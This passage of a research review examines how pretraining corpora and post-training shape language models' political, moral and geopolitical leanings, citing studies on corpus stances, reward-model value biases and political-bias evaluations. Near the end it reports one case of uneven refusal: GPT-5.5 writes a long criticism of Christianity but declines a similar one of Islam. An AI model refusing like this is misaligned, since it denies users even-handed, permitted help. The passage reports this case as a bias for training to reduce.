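Comparing the corpora with one another gives the strongest evidence against a decisive role for any one platform. The stances of the four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96, and the lowest for any pair is 0.93. The Pile combines 22 chosen sources, while RefinedWeb is a filtered web crawl, yet their stances have a correlation of 0.997. If the choice of platforms determined a corpus's political direction, such different methods should produce larger differences.

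The leftward lean therefore seems to come from English web text as a whole, or from features that all four corpora share. Replacing Reddit with another large forum would probably not reverse a model's lean on the environment or welfare.

A correlation only measures whether two patterns rise and fall together, so curation can still affect how strong a stance is. The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from both Olmo 3 pretraining corpora in the strength of their stances on free markets and international cooperation. The eight policies are also very broad, so comparing stances on them could miss a forum's influence on a narrower subject, such as when to break off contact with a relative.

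The close agreement between the corpora also limits what researchers can learn about causes from the study. Corpora with opposite stances would be more informative, because researchers could check whether the models trained on them differed in the same way. Differences between the models in this study probably have other causes. For example, Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, slightly favoured limits on migration, unlike the other models, even though the Pile and RefinedWeb have almost identical stances.

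### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models with both people and documents. They used survey questions on 32 US Supreme Court cases. One case was about whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court ruled that they could not, and 77.4% of Republicans and 29.0% of Democrats agreed with the ruling.

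To estimate the opinion expressed in a corpus, the researchers searched it for keywords from each case. They used Llama 3 70B to score how strongly each matching document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and converted the average score into a probability. They also asked eight models the survey questions 30 times each and compared the results across the 32 cases.

The best evidence comes from two versions of OLMo, the only models whose exact pretraining corpus, Dolma, was available. Their answers correlated with the documents in Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Most models had no significant correlation with the public, Democrats or Republicans. One exception was Llama 3 70B, whose answers correlated at 0.48 with Democrats and 0.53 with RedPajama, a corpus similar to its own training data. A further test found no significant difference between those two correlations, so we can't tell which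 the model resembled more.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models strongly reflect their training data. But most of the models also correlated significantly with corpora they were not known to have been trained on. GPT-4o, for example, resembled Dolma more than it resembled any of the surveyed groups. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly even with the corpora closest to its own training data. A match with Dolma may therefore show only that a model learned from English web text of some kind.

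The measurements are also rough. The search returned between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case in Dolma, and left out very long ones. Searching by keyword can miss people who argue about abortion or guns without naming a case, so news and legal commentary may be overrepresented. Llama 3 70B scored the documents, and its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with a person's. It was also one of the models under study, so the same bias could have affected both its answers and its scores.

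### Tracing answers to documents

Another approach is to search the training data for passages that appear word for word in a model's answers. Farid and colleagues did this with OLMoTrace, a tool that searches an index of the training text. They traced 26,382 English answers that OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3, gave to moral questions. They then ranked the documents matching each answer by how many important words they shared with it.

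More than 90% of the matched documents came from the DCLM web crawl. Wikipedia, academic papers and post-training examples supplied much smaller shares. Only about 3% of the words in the answers belonged to matching passages, and the share was almost the same for correct and incorrect judgements. This is good evidence that the model did not copy its moral arguments from a few documents.

The large share of matches from DCLM, the general web crawl, is not good evidence that platforms were unimportant. DCLM is by far the largest part of OLMo 2's pretraining data, so most matches would come from it even if every source contributed in proportion to its size. It also contains many forum pages, which its filter favours, so a match with DCLM could be a match with Reddit, a newspaper or a personal blog.

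The matches also varied by language. DCLM supplied about half of the matched documents for Chinese answers but only 18% for Russian ones, where more of the matches came from later stages of training. Farid and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen relatively more useful Russian text in those stages. The later data may instead contain explanations written in a similar style, which would produce matches even if the model had learned its moral views earlier. Government control of the press can also make a model's answers differ by language, and word matching would not separate that effect from the others.

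Text matching can show that a phrase was in the training data and find some of the places where it appeared. It is most informative when the phrase is long and distinctive, like the official slogans that Waight and colleagues tested. A phrase such as "you have a right to set boundaries" may appear on thousands of pages, and finding one of them does not show that the model learned it there. The method also misses paraphrases, so it can't trace an attitude that many people express in different words. Farid and colleagues accept that their matches do not show which documents caused a judgement. To show that, researchers would have to retrain the model without the matched documents.

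An easier step would be to sort the matched pages by web domain, since many have recorded addresses. If forums supplied 15% of the crawl but 40% of the matches for questions about family conflicts, that would suggest the model's advice draws heavily on forum language. Researchers would have to compare that 40% with the forum share of matches for questions on other subjects, because informal answers may match informal pages whatever the topic.

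## What post-training changes and what it leaves

In post-training, developers choose which answers an assistant imitates and which ones earn a reward. This mostly changes the habits that these examples and rewards encourage or discourage, and it can leave others as they were, including a slant that came from Reddit, Wikipedia or the web as a whole. Developers could in principle use post-training to remove any such slant, and the sources of the web text would matter much less if they could do so reliably.

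### The base model, reweighted

In one common form of post-training, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the model learns to give high-scoring answers more often. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that a model trained for reward alone collapses onto a very narrow set of answers. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

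average reward − β D(p‖p₀)

Here p₀ is the starting model's probabilities, p is the new model's, and D measures how far apart they are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible p. At the maximum, every answer y must satisfy

R(y) − β (log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

R(y) is the answer's reward, and λ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Solving for p(y) gives the reweighting formula:

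p(y) = p₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is another constant with the same purpose. Training thus multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on that answer's reward. In Bayesian terms, the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers, a and b. Z cancels out, which leaves

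p(a) / p(b) = (p₀(a) / p₀(b)) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

If both answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, whatever the value of β. But when β is small, even a small difference in reward can change the ratio enormously. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10^43 in favor of the answer with the higher reward.

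Take the invented advice site again. The table shows how often a model would recommend breaking off contact in reply to a neutral question, if the only other advice is to stay in touch:

| Post-training | Site shown once | Site shown three times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 68% |
| Both kinds of advice earn the same reward | 55% | 68% |
| Staying in touch earns 0.1 more, β = 0.1 | 31% | 44% |
| Staying in touch earns 0.1 more, β = 0.01 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

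The site's influence on the model's advice survives intact if post-training rewards different advice equally, but can disappear if some advice earns clearly higher rewards. A developer who rewards only politeness and accuracy could leave the advice unchanged. The advice could also change by accident, for example if answers that recommend staying in touch tend to sound warmer and people prefer warm answers.

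The formula describes perfectly completed training, but real training stops short of that. The formula also doesn't cover training on example answers, which usually comes first and works like continued next-token prediction.

### Reward models have leanings too

The rewards often come from a reward model, which is a language model retrained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because that language model also learned from the web, web text can affect the rewards as well as the assistant. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

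Researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward models score possible answers. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 questions about the worst thing, so the scores depended on the question and not just on the words.

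The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The Llama models did not value freedom above love in general. On average, their ten highest-scoring words included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency, compared with five about communion and none about agency for the Gemma models.

The same split appeared before any post-training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that two small base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, gave to 82 nouns. Llama again ranked agency words higher, and Gemma ranked communion words higher.

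They also ran the reweighting formula backwards. If a reward turns one model into another, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities reveals that reward, apart from a constant. Very rare words can distort this measure, so the researchers weighted it by how likely the two models were to use each word:

½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

With Gemma as p and Llama as q, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of post-trained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap usually grew with model size. Meta's and Google's post-training could have contributed to this result, since only the comparison of the two small models used base versions.

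To test whether preference data could remove the gap, the researchers trained reward models from small finished versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. On another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it.

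Even that may not be enough for other models. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from Llama's at the largest amount of data. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, also remained clearly different. That group used a method designed to preserve the original model's language ability, which may have preserved its leanings too.

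The study is good evidence that reward models inherit values from the models they start from, but it doesn't trace those values to Reddit, Wikipedia or any other platform. Meta's and Google's models also differ in design and training. One-word answers are a narrow test, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers.

### Moral distinctions before and after post-training

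A base model may also learn to tell moral concerns apart before anyone trains it to behave well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined seven base models and the finished version of each, using a theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

For each concern, the researchers gave the models about 200 short scenarios and averaged the resulting activations. They subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction in each model's activation space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concern lay further along that direction than comparison posts.

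All five concerns passed this test in all seven base models. Authority was usually the most distinct and loyalty the least. Some distinctions were weak. The lowest scores were only slightly above 0.55, and guessing would score 0.5. Each reported result also comes from the network layer where the separation was largest, which favours high scores.

Post-training affected these distinctions differently in each model family. It made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B changed little by this measure. In both Llama models, however, the directions became more consistent across layers. The share of layers in which moral posts scored on the wrong side of the comparison fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

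Yu and colleagues also steered the models along each direction while giving them a moral questionnaire. The answers usually shifted steadily in the expected direction, so the distinctions affect what models say. Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B easier to steer and the Qwen models harder.

These results concern moral concepts more than moral views. A model needs to recognise disobedience to condemn or praise it. The study shows that pretraining supplies the moral distinctions and that post-training can change how strongly they affect answers. It does not show which side a base model would take. Testing the models on Reddit posts also does not show that they learned the distinctions from Reddit.

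### Taking sides between countries

Some of the strongest evidence that post-training shapes models' values comes from questions about international conflicts. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven open base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the model must choose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles and asked which country acted less justifiably, so that a model couldn't appear biased just by favouring the first option.

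They measured each model's preference for China in log-odds. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. These are the English results for the Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

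Qwen went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 for China. The three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. In all, six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's side, though a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", over one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland".

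Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Qwen's result supports this, but a forced choice might not reveal a bias that a base model has. Mistral's base model, for example, gave almost no probability to either permitted answer. GLM's base model was unusually biased, and the researchers suspect that it had already been trained on some post-training data. The format also affected the size of the measured bias. Qwen's preference for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84 when it explained its reasoning before choosing.

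Their figures are also evidence that pretraining has an influence. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction by chance only about one time in 64. The pattern fits the language gap that Waight and colleagues attribute to state media. However, the Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which could have prompted the models to continue in that style.

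The study can't show whether Alibaba intended Qwen's preference, because training a model to be helpful or to avoid certain requests can also unintentionally change its view of a country.

### Example answers matter more than most preferences

The stage of post-training also matters. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training, using 550 questions on 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o labelled the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

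The models changed quickly when trained on example answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mostly use such datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so they can change its politics without meaning to.

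Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually had less effect. In two popular datasets, the better and worse answers differed mainly in style and length and seldom in position, so the reweighting formula predicts little change in stance. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

They then made artificial pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Always preferring the supportive answer raised support on immigration by 0.53 with one common training method. The stance hardly changed with another method, which strongly penalizes moving away from the starting model. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes, as the formula implies.

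A Google DeepMind team found a similar pattern in commercial models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), the team trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on Google's example answers. On safety tests, including moral dilemmas and harmful requests, these models behaved much like the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of pretraining, and the team doesn't extend the finding to other companies' models.

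### Deliberate changes to political slant

Developers also try to remove political slant directly. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because a US executive order of July 2025 is meant to keep "woke" AI systems out of government (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025).

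OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political perspectives each. A grader checks the answers for five problems, such as one-sided coverage or opinions that the model presents as its own. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Emotional prompts still produced moderate bias, and strongly worded liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show political bias, a figure that is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

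Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides of 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. A model does well if it gives both sides equally detailed and engaged answers. AI News lists scores of 94% to 97% for two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The models ran with different settings, so small differences mean little.

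Both companies used their own models as graders. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample and disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Neither company compared its finished models with their base versions, so the scores measure how balanced the products are but not how much slant post-training removed.

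A model can also avoid taking a side and still treat the two sides differently. In an example from Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, GPT-5.5 wrote a long criticism of Christianity but declined to make a similar attack on Islam, offering a narrower criticism instead. The researchers tested many such pairs, including socialism and capitalism. One score measures how evenly the model frames the two subjects, and the other averages how helpful its answers are:

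| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The extra training used only about 500 prompts for each score. It rewarded balanced framing and substantive answers, and performance also improved on a test that the training didn't target. Before the training, Qwen3-14B's choices implied that it valued the lives of white people above those of other racial groups. Afterwards, the implied valuations were much closer to equal.

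Post-training can change subtle assumptions as well as stated opinions, at least when a reward distinguishes between them. But the result depends on what counts as balanced. Phan and colleagues defined balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both written by a language model.

### Questions that post-training does not ask

Post-training probably has the most influence on explicit policy questions, because developers test models on them and can easily recognise a slanted answer. Even so, it doesn't replace every view. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most policy questions, but it reversed the model's leaning on a few, as it did for both sizes of Llama on stay-at-home parenting.

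When a finished model leans the same way as the web, post-training may have left the web's slant in place or added its own. For example, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that Olmo 3's post-training data leans further left than its web text.

Post-training also has a large effect on tone. The preference pairs that Bhatia and colleagues examined differ mainly in style, so training on them directly rewards some ways of writing over others. A forum could therefore strongly affect a base model's tone but have very little effect on the finished assistant's.

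Post-training has more difficulty changing assumptions that a prompt doesn't ask about. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a study in which models showed little open prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial bias when African American English was the only sign of race. The contrast was especially clear in models trained with human feedback. Another study it cites found that additional preference training reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. Post-training can also add bias. In a hiring test, post-trained models favoured women and Black applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, and these effects were much weaker in base models.

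A platform's influence may last longest in everyday judgements, such as when to forgive a friend or lend money to a brother. Many answers to such questions are polite, safe and reasonable, so a reward model could score them almost equally even if they recommend opposite things. This prediction follows from the reweighting formula, but researchers have yet to test it on a platform's text. If raters consistently prefer one kind of advice, their preferences would override the platform's influence here too.

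Pretraining can also affect how well later training works. In the Twitter experiment, the added instructions only partly repaired Llama 3 8B. In contrast, including some 4chan text in pretraining made models easier to steer away from toxicity. The same post-training can therefore produce different results in two base models, even when its examples and rewards cover the behaviour in question.
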